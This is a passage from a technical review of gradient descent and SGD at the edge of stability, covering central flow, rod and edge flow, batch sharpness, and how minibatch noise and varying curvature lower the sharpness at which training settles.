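Central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where S is at most 2/η. The learning rate sets both how fast the flow moves and how large the region is. At any given point, the confinement can only reduce how fast the loss falls per unit of training time. The CIFAR-10 run at η = 0.16 is consistent with this, since its 329 steps amount to a training time of about 53, compared with 14.91 for gradient flow. The run was faster in practice only because each step was much longer.

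The derivation isn't a proof, so the evidence for central flow comes from experiments. Cohen and colleagues tested it on six architectures, including a vision transformer and a recurrent network, with training sets of about 1,000 examples. The flow stayed close to gradient descent in parameter space. It also predicted the variance of the swings and the smoothed loss, L(w) + tr(C)/η. It was less accurate at higher learning rates, with cross-entropy loss, and in networks with rectified linear units. At very high rates, gradient descent sometimes diverged partway through training, which central flow never does.

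### A different force from the gradient-norm penalty

Barrett and Dherin's penalty, (η/4)|∇L|², also describes an effect of finite steps, but its force acts throughout training, is proportional to the gradient and exists even on a quadratic. The force in central flow comes from third derivatives, so it is absent on a quadratic. It is zero until the sharpness reaches 2/η, and is then just strong enough to stop the sharpness from rising further. On the floor of the valley ½h(y)x², the penalty has no slope, but an oscillation across the valley still pushes the parameters towards its wider part.

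Cohen and colleagues compared gradient descent with three approximations in a small convolutional network at η = 0.01: gradient flow, gradient flow with the penalty, and central flow. Below the threshold, gradient flow already matched gradient descent well, and the penalty improved the match slightly. At the edge of stability, gradient flow drifted away from gradient descent with or without the penalty, while central flow stayed close. Most of the effect of finite steps in this run therefore came from the oscillation.

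This complicates the experiments in which an explicit gradient penalty improved full-batch training. On a quadratic with curvature λ, adding the penalty (τ/4)|∇L|² changes the factor per step to 1 − ηλ − ½ητλ². Gradient descent then becomes unstable when λ exceeds

(√(1 + 4τ/η) − 1)/τ

For η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the limit is about 78 instead of 200, and the sharpness of a network trained with these settings levelled off near 78. Even the theory's coefficient, τ = η, lowers the limit from 2/η to about 1.24/η. Cohen and colleagues therefore hypothesise that some of the improvement in test accuracy comes from the tighter limit on sharpness.

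### Which motions to average

The central flow can't be a limit as η tends to zero, because the sharpness then stays below 2/η. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, kept η fixed and considered a loss g + εh, where g is a valley with a level floor, h gives the floor a slope, and ε is small. Training then has three time scales.

| Motion | Steps it takes, by order of magnitude | At ε = 0.0001 | Central flow | Rod flow and edge flow |
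|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips across the valley | 1 | 1 | Averages it | Average it |
| Self-stabilisation cycle | 1/√ε | 100 | Averages it | Follow it |
| Drift along the valley | 1/ε | 10,000 | Follows it | Follow it |

Central flow is the leading term of an expansion in √ε, and the self-stabilisation cycle is the next. Berthier describes this as a formal derivation rather than a theorem, and it assumes that the limiting path never exceeds the threshold. This assumption failed in a two-parameter example with no slope across the valley. The oscillation in x became so small during stable training that it took a long time to grow back. The parameters moved well past the threshold before the oscillation had any effect, and then the run diverged.

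The expansion also shows that, with one eigenvalue at the threshold, the cycles in the example fade if the valley is asymmetric enough and grow if it isn't. In networks they seem to fade, for unknown reasons. With several eigenvalues at the threshold, a single displacement usually can't balance all the forces, so the parameters have to keep moving for the forces to balance on average. This explains why the fluctuations persist in experiments.

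Rod flow and edge flow average out only the flips in sign from one step to the next. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two successive iterates as the ends of a rod and follows the rod's midpoint and the square of its half-length, which doesn't change when the displacement between the iterates flips sign. The paper proves that the model has the correct stability threshold on a quadratic. On the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, with S above 2/η and Q positive, the model's oscillations settle at w² = (S − 2/η)/Q, the same size as those of gradient descent.

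Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, used separate equations for the midpoint, direction and size of the swing. The size grows at a rate proportional to S − 2/η. The limit on sharpness follows from these equations, whereas central flow imposes it. In Marion's experiments, edge flow also reproduced the first oscillations of the sharpness, which the original rod flow could miss. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, corrected the error that had caused rod flow to miss them and showed that averaging rod flow over the self-stabilisation cycle gives central flow. They also derived versions of both flows for Adam.

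The finer models contain more information but have not been much more accurate. According to Berthier, they produce the right kind of cycle but often get its size or timing wrong. The central flow may therefore be detailed enough for questions about where training ends up.

### Some training examples gain and others lose

The limit on sharpness doesn't affect all training examples equally. If ℓ is the average loss on some group of examples, the oscillation changes it at the rate −½ησ²∇S·∇ℓ. For the whole training set, ∇S·∇L is negative at the edge of stability, so the oscillation slows learning. If ∇S·∇ℓ is positive for a group, the oscillation makes the loss on that group fall faster, while the loss on other examples falls more slowly.

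Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, tested this on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and trucks. They trained a network with full batches and squared loss until its sharpness reached 2/η, then continued one copy at the same learning rate and another at half that rate. The lower rate took the second copy away from the edge until its sharpness reached the new threshold of 4/η. They compared the two copies at equal training time on four groups of 50 images.

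| Group | Copy with the lower loss |
|---|---|
| Typical images with correct labels | Half rate |
| Images near the boundary between the classes | Half rate |
| Images shifted far away from the other class | Original rate, at the edge |
| Typical images with wrong labels | Original rate, at the edge |

Two further experiments support an explanation based on gradients. When the team shifted each image by the same distance but in its own random direction, the images' gradients no longer lined up with the sharpest direction, and the shifted group lost most of its advantage. Under cross-entropy loss, the gradients of the shifted images shrank once the network classified them confidently, and only the mislabelled images benefited from training at the edge of stability.

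The shifted images are artificial, but a weaker pattern appeared in the unaltered data. At the edge, the gradients of images far from their class average tended to line up with the sharpest direction (correlation 0.39, compared with −0.11 earlier in training). The trade-off also appeared in convolutional and residual networks, and weakened as the number of classes grew. Training at the edge also helped the network fit wrong labels, so learning unusual examples faster isn't always an advantage. The team's evidence on performance with new data is preliminary.

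### Progressive sharpening remains unexplained

These theories describe what happens once the sharpness reaches 2/η, but they don't explain why it rises. Damian and colleagues assume that it does. The central flow doesn't require this assumption, but it is identical to gradient flow if the sharpness never reaches the threshold.

In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found less progressive sharpening in wider and shallower networks and on easier tasks. Under one way of scaling the weights, the Hessian of an infinitely wide network doesn't change during training, so its sharpness can't rise. With cross-entropy loss, sharpness usually falls near the end of training, because the loss curves less as the network's predictions become more confident. Researchers have partly explained the rise in sharpness for some simple models, including a two-layer network, but not for networks in general.

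Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers a more general argument for why training reaches 2/η. If a step of gradient descent has length d, and r is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by exactly

−(d²/2η)(2 − ηr)

Summing over a run shows that if the loss stays bounded and the sum of d² grows without limit, the average of r, weighted by d², tends to 2/η. This holds for any twice-differentiable loss that is bounded below, from any starting point. But the condition on d² excludes stable training, because if ηr stays below 2 by a fixed margin, the same formula makes the sum of d² finite. The theorem therefore gives the average curvature along a run when the sum of d² diverges, but doesn't explain why descent leads networks into sharper regions.

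## Minibatch training at the limit of stability (2021–2026)

In full-batch training, the sharpness rises to 2/η and stays there, but in minibatch training it usually levels off below 2/η, at lower values for smaller batches. Explaining this first requires defining stability for SGD, since each step uses a different loss with a different curvature.

### Which minima SGD can stay near

A linear stability analysis replaces each single-example loss with its quadratic approximation at a minimum to determine whether SGD stays near that minimum. If the network fits every example exactly, all the single-example gradients are zero at the minimum. A step on minibatch B then multiplies the displacement from the minimum by I − ηH_B, where H_B is the Hessian of the minibatch loss.

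As under gradient descent, the average displacement shrinks if the sharpness is below 2/η. The average squared displacement can grow even then, because H_B varies from step to step. In 2018, Wu, Ma and E gave a sufficient condition for it to stay bounded. Ma and Ying found an exact condition in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (2021), but checking it means solving a large constrained optimisation problem.

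Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, solved that problem and obtained an explicit threshold. A simpler necessary condition shows its main features. For a direction v of length one, let a be the curvature of the full loss along v, and Γ₁ the variance of the single-example curvatures along v. SGD is stable in mean square only if every v with positive curvature satisfies

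a + qΓ₁/a ≤ 2/η, where q = (n − b)/(b(n − 1))

For batches much smaller than the dataset, q is about 1/b. With one parameter, the condition reduces to the one in the earlier scalar example with fluctuating curvature. The exact condition replaces the direction v with a covariance matrix for the displacement, because noise transfers variance from one direction to others. The generalised sharpness is the largest value the left-hand side can then take, and SGD is stable if it is below 2/η.

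In the first section's problem, which has 100 examples with orthogonal feature vectors, each example's loss has curvature 2 along that example's feature vector, and the full loss has sharpness 0.02.

| Batch size | Generalised sharpness | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 50 |
| 100 (full batch) | 0.02 | 100 |

Mulayoff and Michaeli prove that a larger batch never lowers the threshold. They also show that SGD has the same threshold as an algorithm that takes a single-example step with probability q and a full-batch step otherwise. From this they conclude that even moderate batches make SGD about as stable as gradient descent, but that depends on the data. In the example above, the limit at b = 10 is only a tenth of the full-batch limit. Their bound on the batch size needed for this grows with the variance of the single-example Hessians,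 so the conclusion suits datasets whose examples have similar curvature.

They tested the theory on networks with one hidden layer, trained on part of MNIST with squared loss. Large initial weights and a slowly rising learning rate forced each run out of an unstable region and into a stable minimum. For batches of 32 or more, the final sharpness was almost exactly 2/η. For batches of one and two it was far lower, but the left-hand side of the condition above, maximised over v, matched 2/η over a wide range of learning rates. The theory therefore gave the correct threshold, but the runs were designed to end there, so they don't show that ordinary training does.

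When a model can't fit all its data, the threshold is the same, but SGD fluctuates in the steep directions instead of converging. If the single-example gradients have components along flat directions, SGD also takes a random walk along them, which can change the model without changing the loss.

These results show that the mean square can't stay bounded at certain minima, but they don't determine which of the remaining minima SGD reaches. Most runs can also converge to a minimum where the mean square diverges, as in earlier examples. A real network that becomes unstable may move to a region of lower curvature. Mulayoff and Michaeli left open whether SGD has a self-stabilising mechanism like that of gradient descent.

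### Batch sharpness

The generalised sharpness is impractical to compute for a network, since it involves a matrix with p² rows for p parameters. Andreyev and Beneventano instead track a quantity that one can estimate from a sample of minibatches. Writing g_B for the gradient of the minibatch loss and E for the average over minibatches, they define

batch sharpness = E[g_Bᵀ H_B g_B] / E[|g_B|²]

If the loss on a minibatch is quadratic, a step of −ηg_B changes it by −η|g_B|² + ½η² g_Bᵀ H_B g_B. On average, the step therefore lowers that loss exactly when batch sharpness is below 2/η. With the 100 orthogonal examples, batch sharpness is 2 for batches of one and 0.2 for batches of ten, the same as the generalised sharpness.

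Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network on 8,000 or 32,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared loss. They repeated some of the tests on SVHN. Batch sharpness rose during early training and then hovered around 2/η, whatever the batch size, while the loss kept falling. They call this regime the edge of stochastic stability. The sharpness of the full loss stopped rising at the same time, but at a lower level. Occasionally a run of unusually sharp minibatches made batch sharpness and the loss spike, after which batch sharpness dropped and began to climb again.

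To find out which quantity limits training, they changed the settings partway through runs on 32,000 images.

| Change | Batch sharpness | Sharpness of the full loss |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate | Spikes, then settles at the new, lower 2/η | Ends lower |
| Smaller batch | Spikes, then returns to 2/η | Ends lower |
| Lower learning rate | Dips, then rises to the new, higher 2/η | Rises, but less than in a run at the lower rate throughout |
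| Larger batch | Falls, then rises back to 2/η | Rises |

The first row is the most informative. The full-loss sharpness was below both the old and the new value of 2/η, so raising the learning rate should have made no difference if full-loss sharpness had set the limit. The third row shows that the final full-loss sharpness also depends on the history of the run. Nobody has explained why batch sharpness dips at first when the learning rate falls.

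Andreyev and Beneventano support the experiments by proving that, for quadratic losses, the average squared minibatch gradient grows exponentially if the sharpness is at most 2/η but batch sharpness exceeds 2/η + cη, for some absolute constant c.

The theorem seems to need a further condition. Consider a model with one parameter w and ten examples with losses ½aw², where a is 1 for nine examples and 10 for the tenth. With batches of one and η = 0.3, batch sharpness is 1,009/109 ≈ 9.3, well above 2/η ≈ 6.7. Yet each step multiplies the average of w² by 0.9 × 0.7² + 0.1 × 2² = 0.84, so the parameter and its gradients shrink in mean square. (Multiplying the curvatures by 100 and dividing η by 100 makes cη negligible without changing this outcome.) The generalised sharpness is about 5.7, below 2/η, so it correctly indicates stability. The case for batch sharpness as the limit in networks therefore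 rests mainly on the experiments.

Those cover only image classification, mostly at fixed learning rates, and leave out momentum and Adam. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) extends the stability analysis to momentum. With large batches, momentum of strength μ raises the curvature threshold to 2(1 + μ)/η, as in full-batch training. With small batches, where the variation in curvature dominates, SGD with momentum behaves like plain SGD at the rate η/(1 − μ), and the threshold drops to 2(1 − μ)/η. At η = 0.01 and μ = 0.9, the two thresholds are 380 and 20, compared with 200 without momentum.

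### Noise alone can produce the number 2/η

SGD at a fixed learning rate oscillates even where the loss is flat and training is stable, so oscillation doesn't mean training has reached a stability limit. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore distinguish noise-driven from curvature-driven oscillation. The earlier quadratic with constant noise shows only noise-driven oscillation. Below the stability threshold, a higher learning rate just makes the fluctuations larger.

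Noise-driven oscillation also produces a ratio close to 2/η, which one could mistake for a sign of a stability limit. The ratio is

E[g_Bᵀ H g_B] / |∇L|²

with the Hessian H of the full loss in place of H_B, and the full gradient in the denominator. On a quadratic with curvature λ and constant noise, Yaida's relation from the section on the failure of the approximation implies that the ratio equals 2/η exactly, once one averages its numerator and denominator over the stationary distribution. The value of λ doesn't matter. For λ = 1 and η = 0.1, the ratio is 20 but batch sharpness is only 1, because every minibatch loss has curvature 1.

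In curvature-driven oscillation, steps overshoot because the minibatch losses curve too sharply for the learning rate, and the parameters may leave the region. Raising the learning rate or cutting the batch size distinguishes the two kinds of oscillation, because noise-driven oscillation grows and then settles, while curvature-driven oscillation leads to a spike.

In the networks, the ratio was near 2/η for most of training, including while sharpness was still rising. Changing the settings caused spikes only after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. This is good evidence that batch sharpness carries information that the ratio doesn't. It also means that noise-driven oscillation doesn't stop progressive sharpening.

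### Adding noise to full-batch training

If the noise in the gradient were all that mattered, full-batch gradient descent with suitable added noise should level off at the same sharpness as SGD. Andreyev and Beneventano compared SGD using batches of 16 with three kinds of noisy gradient descent:

- Random Gaussian weights on the training examples, which make both the gradient and the curvature vary from step to step, as minibatches do.
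- Gaussian noise with only the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance, so that the noise is independent between parameters.
- Isotropic Gaussian noise, with the same variance in every direction.

Only the random weights kept the sharpness well below 2/η. With diagonal or isotropic noise, the sharpness didn't settle at the lower level that SGD reached.

This is compatible with the finding of Li, Malladi and Arora that Gaussian noise with SGD's covariance preserves test accuracy. They measured accuracy on new data, whereas Andreyev and Beneventano measured the curvature of the training loss. Networks can differ in curvature and classify equally well, as explained in the section on slow movement among solutions. The noise also differed, because Li, Malladi and Arora matched the full covariance, including the correlations between parameters.

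Those correlations could matter a great deal. In the earlier scalar example with fluctuating curvature, the gradient noise at w has variance σ² + Γw², where Γ is the variance of the curvature. If gradient descent has Gaussian noise with this variance, updated as w changes, the variance of w follows the same equation as in SGD, so the mean-square threshold is the same. This also holds for many parameters if the noise has SGD's full covariance at every point.

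Andreyev and Beneventano state that injected noise fails even when its covariance matches that of SGD's noise, but the Gaussian variants they describe either match only the diagonal of that covariance or are isotropic. The natural next experiment would be to inject noise with the full covariance and record both sharpness and test accuracy.

They argue that standard SDEs can't describe where SGD settles because these equations use only the mean of the minibatch Hessians. The same calculation shows that this is true only if the noise covariance is constant. If the covariance changes with the parameters, it includes the variance of the curvature through terms like Γw². Even then, the SDE lacks the squared full gradient identified in the section on the failure of the approximation, so it has no threshold at 2/η.

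### Why noise lowers the sharpness

Batch sharpness near 2/η doesn't by itself determine how far below 2/η the full-loss sharpness will settle. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive a formula for this gap by adding noise to the self-stabilisation equations of Damian and colleagues. As in the previous section, x is the displacement along the sharpest direction, y is the sharpness minus 2/η, α is the rate at which descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. The equations become

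x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

where ζ is the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, with mean zero and variance σ².

Suppose that the averages of y and x² have stopped changing. The second equation then requires x² to average 2α/β, as it does without noise. Squaring the first equation, and treating x² and y as uncorrelated, gives

average x² = (1 + ηy)² × average x² + η²σ²

When ηy is small, (1 + ηy)² is about 1 + 2ηy, so

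y = −ησ²/(2 × average x²) = −ηβσ²/(4α)

The sharpness therefore settles at 2/η − ηβσ²/(4α).

The oscillation must reach a certain size to cancel progressive sharpening. In full-batch training, only instability can sustain an oscillation of that size. In SGD, noise keeps pushing the parameters along the sharpest direction, so the oscillation reaches the required size even though that direction is slightly stable. In the previous section's example, η = 0.01, α = 5 and β = 100,000. With σ² = 0.1, the sharpness settles at 195, which is 5 below the stability threshold of 2/η = 200. Doubling the batch size halves σ² and therefore halves this gap.

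Liao and colleagues also prove that SGD stays close to a more detailed version of these equations. As in the full-batch theorem, the guarantee holds for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, about one cycle of self-stabilisation. The theorem also restricts how strong the noise can be. The formula for the gap further assumes a stationary state, constant coefficients, and no correlation between x² and y. A stationary state normally takes many cycles to establish, so the proof doesn't show that SGD itself settles at the predicted level.

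### Does the gap follow a power law?

The main experiments used a fully connected tanh network, 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, squared loss and η = 0.01. Sharpness levelled off at 207.8 under gradient descent, 207.4 under SGD with batches of 1,000, and 190.8 under SGD with batches of 50. The gap at batches of 50 was much larger for a convolutional network, whose sharpness was about 131 under SGD and 202 under gradient descent. In that case ηy is about −0.69, too large in magnitude for the approximation used to derive the formula.

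If α, β and the single-example noise are the same at every batch size, the gap should be proportional to 1/b. In the fully connected network, Liao and colleagues found that the gap fell as b^(−1.27) and the noise variance along the sharpest direction fell as b^(−1.21). Part of the departure from 1/b comes from drawing minibatches without replacement from only 5,000 images. When βσ² was rescaled to match the gap at a batch size of 50, it also closely matched the gap at the other batch sizes, so α doesn't seem to change much with batch size at a fixed learning rate.

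At a batch size of 200, the gap shrank from 4.27 to 2.29 when the learning rate η rose from 0.005 to 0.02. With constant coefficients, it would have grown in proportion to η, so if the formula is right, the ratio βσ²/α must have fallen by a factor of about 7.5. Liao and colleagues accept that these quantities depend on η, since training at a different rate levels off in a different part of the loss surface. The formula is consistent with the result, but it couldn't have predicted it without a theory of how the coefficients change.

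Andreyev and Beneventano had found no universal power law in batch size. Across several architectures and learning rates, their plots of the gap against b curved on logarithmic axes, where a power law would give a straight line. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, partly because the two teams measured the gap from different baselines. Liao and colleagues subtract SGD's sharpness from that of gradient descent, while Andreyev and Beneventano subtract it from 2/η. Measured from 2/η, the gap in the fully connected network is 9.2 at a batch size of 50 and −7.4 at 1,000, and a power law can't fit a gap that changes sign.

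Liao and colleagues also fitted only a limited range of batch sizes in one network. Andreyev and Beneventano attribute the failure of power laws to the path of training, because runs with different batch sizes sharpen differently and reach different regions of parameter space. If so, α, β and the single-example noise in the formula vary with b. The formula is therefore compatible with both a law close to 1/b in one setting and no power law across many settings.

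The absolute size of the gap remains untested. Calculating it requires α on the constrained path that SGD oscillates around, but Liao and colleagues measured α at SGD's current parameters, where it was often negative. A negative α would make the formula predict a sharpness above 2/η.

Their measurements of batch sharpness aren't an exact test of the earlier finding either, because they averaged the ratio g_Bᵀ H_B g_B/|g_B|² over 30 minibatches. The original definition divides the average of g_Bᵀ H_B g_B by the average of |g_B|², which gives more weight to minibatches with large gradients. At batch size 100 they measured about 183, below both 2/η = 200 and the sharpness of the full loss.

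With cross-entropy loss, the convolutional network never reached the edge of stability, so the mechanism did not operate. Sharpness peaked at around 85 to 105 and then fell to between 14 and 18, with little difference between batch sizes.

### Equations for the mean and covariance

Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, imagine many runs of SGD from similar starting points and follow the mean m and covariance C of their parameters. This broader approach covers all directions at once and doesn't assume that training has reached a stationary state.

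The derivation starts from one discrete step. Averaging the gradient over runs that are spread around m, and expanding it to second order in their deviations, gives −∇L − ½∇tr(CH) for the average movement per unit of time. For the covariance, a step multiplies each run's deviation by I − ηH_B and adds noise. Subtracting the old covariance from the new one and dividing by η leads to

Dm = −∇L − ½∇tr(CH)

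DC = −(CH + HC) + η⟨H_B C H_B⟩ + ηΣ + (a term with third derivatives)

The angle brackets denote an average over minibatches, and ∇tr(CH) treats C as fixed. The symbol D stands for d/dt + (η/2)d²/dt², which approximates the change over one step divided by η.

The standard SDE has −(CH + HC) and ηΣ but lacks the part of η⟨H_B C H_B⟩ that remains with full batches, ηHCH. This is the term that restores the threshold. In full-batch training, the variance c along an eigenvector with curvature λ obeys

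Dc = −2λc + ηλ²c = λ(ηλ − 2)c

The right-hand side is positive when λ exceeds 2/η. Without the term ηλ²c, the variance would shrink at every positive curvature. On a quadratic, the right-hand side equals the change in variance over one step of gradient descent, divided by η, so the threshold is exact. The speed of growth or decay is only approximate when ηλ isn't small, because D is an approximation.

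The equation for m has the same form as central flow. In central flow, the limit on sharpness determines C, but here C has its own equation, and the limit follows from how m and C interact.

To close the equations, Schmid and Murray ignore the third and higher cumulants of the distribution, as if it were Gaussian, and assume that the runs stay close enough together for a second-order expansion of the gradient to be accurate. They show what happens otherwise in a one-parameter example, where 10,000 runs of gradient descent start close together on a slope leading down to a sharp minimum. At η = 0.1, the curvature near that minimum exceeded 2/η. The equations correctly predicted that the runs would escape, but the predicted variance grew without limit as the runs approached the minimum and escaped, so Schmid and Murray had to stop the calculation at step 4 and restart it from the simulated mean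 and variance at step 7.

### Tests on a linear network and binary MNIST

The first network test used a two-layer linear network with two units per layer and eight parameters. Starting from small weights, it learns the two parts of its task one after the other and passes near saddle points on the way. Schmid and Murray compared their equations with 800 runs of SGD from the same starting point. At low learning rates and large batches, gradient flow predicted the average loss about as well as their equations did. At higher rates and smaller batches, their equations were much more accurate for both the loss and the direction in which the average parameters moved.

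They also predicted when the runs would spread apart near the saddle points and come back together. But they overestimated the peak spread, and the error increased as the batches got smaller and the distribution of parameters became more skewed.

For the second test, Schmid and Murray trained a network with 4,753 parameters to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They ran 256 copies for 200 steps from the same partly trained starting point, so all the variance came from minibatch noise. For batches of 256 or more, the equations predicted the average parameters to within sampling error and the total variance, which ranged over two orders of magnitude, to within 10%.

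Setting C to zero in the equation for the mean increased the prediction error by a median of 4% to 13%, with larger increases at smaller batch sizes. The spread of the parameters therefore had a real but small effect on their average path in this test.

At batch sizes of 128 and below, the Gaussian assumption began to fail. Schmid and Murray estimated a tail index for the losses across the copies, where a value below 2 implies infinite variance. The error in the predicted variance grew as the index fell, and at a batch size of 32 some ensembles diverged. Repeated multiplication by random minibatch Hessians can produce heavy tails, as in the regression models of Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues. A theory that tracks only means and covariances can predict little once the covariance is infinite or determined by a few extreme runs.

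### Varying curvature lowers the threshold itself

Liao and colleagues treat minibatch noise as a random push that is independent of the displacement, so their threshold stays at 2/η and SGD merely settles below it. In the equations of Schmid and Murray, the term η⟨H_B C H_B⟩ also includes the variation in curvature between minibatches, and this lowers the threshold. Let κ be the variance of the single-example curvatures along the sharpest direction, divided by the square of their mean. Apart from a small correction, the variance along that direction stays finite only if the sharpness is below

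2/(η(1 + κ/b))

This is Mulayoff and Michaeli's condition along a single direction, for minibatches drawn with replacement. For η = 0.01 and κ = 4, the threshold is 160 with a batch size of 16 and 194 with a batch size of 128.

Schmid and Murray checked the formula on a tanh network with 545 parameters. At points along a full-batch run, they moved pairs of copies of the network slightly apart along the sharpest direction, one to each side, took one step with the same minibatch for both, and measured whether the mean squared distance between them grew. Using the same minibatch cancels the random push and leaves only the effect of curvature. The measured thresholds agreed well with the formula. The third-derivative correction changed the prediction by less than 1%.

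Both effects probably contribute to the low sharpness of SGD, but neither calculation gives the final sharpness in a network. Schmid and Murray point out that minibatch noise creates variance in many directions, and that all of this variance affects the sharpness through ∇tr(CH). Formulas such as Liao and colleagues' are therefore incomplete, because they use only the noise along the sharpest direction.

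The lowered threshold isn't a strict limit either, because it applies to the mean square. A typical run can remain bounded up to a higher threshold. When the variation in curvature is small, this threshold is about as far above 2/η as the mean-square threshold is below it. In the example with batches of 128, the two thresholds are about 194 and 206. Researchers still don't know where between the two thresholds training settles. The equations require the full covariance matrix, so nobody has tested them on networks with more than a few thousand parameters.
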